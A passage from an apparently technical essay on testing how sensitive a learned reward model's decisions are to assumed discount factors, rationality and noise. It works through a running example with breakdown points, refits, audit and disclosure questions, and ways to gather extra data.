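| Estimate | r = 3.34, which makes waiting worth 3.02 to the system |
| 95% interval for the value of waiting | 2.81 to 3.23 with the assumptions fixed; 1.86 to 5.55 for any γ from 0.90 to 0.99 |
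| Elasticity of the value of waiting | −10 for γ; −0.5 for β |
| Breakdown points | γ = 0.968; β = 1.53; noise 0.012 nats from logistic, or 0.046 if symmetric |
| Joint breakdown for γ and β | Errors of about 12% of each range (0.90 to 0.99 and 0.5 to 2) |
| Refits with three values each of γ and β | Value of waiting from 1.50 to 7.78; decision reversed in three of nine, at γ = 0.99 with β = 1 or 2, and at γ = 0.95 with β = 2 |
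| Planted-bias tests | Regret of 0.50 for a person with γ = 0.99; none for γ = 0.90 |
| Unlisted influences | Decision reversed if they explain more than 7.3 percentage points of the waiting |

A reader who believes that γ is 0.97 can see that this is past the breakdown point, so the system should take the immediate option. The reader can then use the elasticity to estimate the new value of waiting. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.97 is a 2.1% increase, so the value of waiting falls by about 21%, to 2.39. The exact value is 2.45.

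Readers who disagree about several assumptions can add up the effects of changing each one, as Jørgensen suggests. Suppose a reader thinks γ is 0.93 and β is 1.5. The change in γ adds about 0.64 to the value of waiting and the change in β subtracts about 0.76, which gives an estimate of 2.90. The exact value is 3.11, and the system waits in either case.

Using the derivatives alone would have given breakdown points of about 0.966 for γ and 1.34 for β. The γ estimate is close to correct, but the β estimate is 0.19 too low, so the builder should calculate breakdown points from refits wherever possible.

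A reader who rejects exponential discounting can still use the page. The system should wait whenever the person's weight on a reward ten periods away is below 0.72. For a hyperbolic discounter, whose weight is 1/(1 + kt), the system should wait whenever k is above 0.038.

### Objections to the proposal

A large network may have no unique best fit, so the derivative of its reward may not exist. A decision can still be well defined when the reward is not. Van der Laan and colleagues show that even the uninformative reward log π(a | s) is enough to compare the values of two policies. It differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. The discounted shaping terms cancel along any course of action except for −Φ at the starting state, so they change the value of every policy by the same amount.

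This reply depends on the system using the same transitions and discount factor as the person. It therefore fails in the version of the running example with an unknown payoff after five periods, because the system there discounts by 0.99. When a decision is not identified, the builder can refit the model with several seeds and penalties and report how often the decision changes. If it changes often, readers learn that the data did not determine the decision.

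The proposal also covers only the assumptions someone thought to list. Andrews and colleagues' Λ partly addresses this limit, because it also works for influences nobody listed. In the running example, the decision reverses once influences unrelated to the prize add more than 0.345 to the log-odds of waiting. This corresponds to the 7.3 percentage points on the last line of the page. The calculation covers defaults, habits and overlooked options, but it can't show whether any of them is present.

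Builders could also choose flattering ranges. With β = 1 and γ between 0.93 and 0.96, the value of waiting runs from 3.74 to 2.72, and the decision looks safe. A breakdown point does not depend on the range, so readers can compare 0.968 with whatever values they consider plausible. Choosing a flattering decision is harder to detect. If the builder had reported only the choice between waiting and an option worth 1.4, the report would have shown the system waiting in all nine refits. An outside auditor could prevent this by randomly sampling the decisions to report from those the deployed system makes.

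More seriously, a good report may give false assurance. A reward can be insensitive to γ, β and the noise distribution and still be wrong because raters misunderstood the task. Training can also expose weaknesses that the original data did not. *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models tended to disagree more as the language model trained on one of them changed. Builders should therefore repeat the calculations on responses from the trained system rather than rely on held-out comparisons. Even then, the procedure can find faults in a reward model but can't show that it is correct. Skalse and Abate recommend that people also examine the learned rewards themselves, which could reveal problems that varying the assumptions would not.

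Cost matters most for models that engineers retrain often. A company that retrains every week fits 52 models a year. If the full procedure took 12 extra fits, running it once a year would add 23% to the training bill, and running it every week would multiply the bill by 13. The company could run the final-layer calculation every week and the full procedure when it adopts a new source of comparisons or a new behavioural model, or when the weekly results change sharply. It should also run the full procedure at fixed intervals, because the final-layer calculation can miss changes in the features.

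Some builders will not want to publish any of this. Confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse, because the share of decisions that change under another assumption reveals neither the raters' answers nor the model's weights. It is harder to decide whether disclosure should be compulsory. If it is voluntary, builders with poor results can stay silent. A detailed requirement could encourage builders to do well on a standard list and test nothing else. A short compulsory list of decisions, assumptions and breakdown points, with code that an auditor can run on other decisions, would reduce both problems. Nobody has yet tried such a rule for reward models, so its effects are a matter of judgement.

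### Acting on a poor result

The running example gives a poor result, since γ = 0.968 is well inside the range of 0.90 to 0.99, but the decision may still be right. Across the nine refits, the system loses at most 1.00 by waiting (when waiting is worth 1.50) and at most 5.28 by taking the immediate option (when waiting is worth 7.78). If the builder has no other evidence and the stakes are small, letting the system wait is reasonable. Delaying deployment makes more sense when a plausible error would reverse the decision and the wrong choice would do serious, irreversible harm. The builder could also deploy the system but have it ask the person whenever the decision is fragile.

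Sometimes the builder can remove the dependence by changing what the model has to estimate. In the running example, the decision depends on γ only because the system may be more patient than the person. If the system used the person's discount factor, γ would no longer matter, and the system would take the option worth 2.5 unless β were below 0.67. Sensitivity analysis can't settle whose patience the system should use, but the builder should make that choice openly.

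Other data can help when the existing choices cannot test the assumption. Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other sources of information. Here, the builder could offer the prize after five periods. If β = 1 and y₅ and y₁₀ are the log-odds of waiting at the two delays, then

r = (1 + y₅)² / (1 + y₁₀),

which does not contain γ. If the person waited in 83% of 1,000 new choices, the estimate of r would still be 3.34, and the 95% interval for the value of waiting would be about 2.58 to 3.46. The system could then wait without the builder having assumed a discount factor. However, the breakdown point for β would fall from 1.53 to 1.31, so the builder would need better evidence about β.

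People may also answer new questions differently from old ones. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot requests extra demonstrations that target what it has misunderstood. People attend to different features in these demonstrations, so the paper uses the same reward for the original and extra demonstrations but a separate rationality coefficient for each set. In the running example, if the person were more careful in the five-period choices, with β = 1.5, a builder who still assumed β = 1 would estimate r at 5.70 instead of 3.34. If each round included some choices between two immediate options of known value, the builder could measure β separately for each round.
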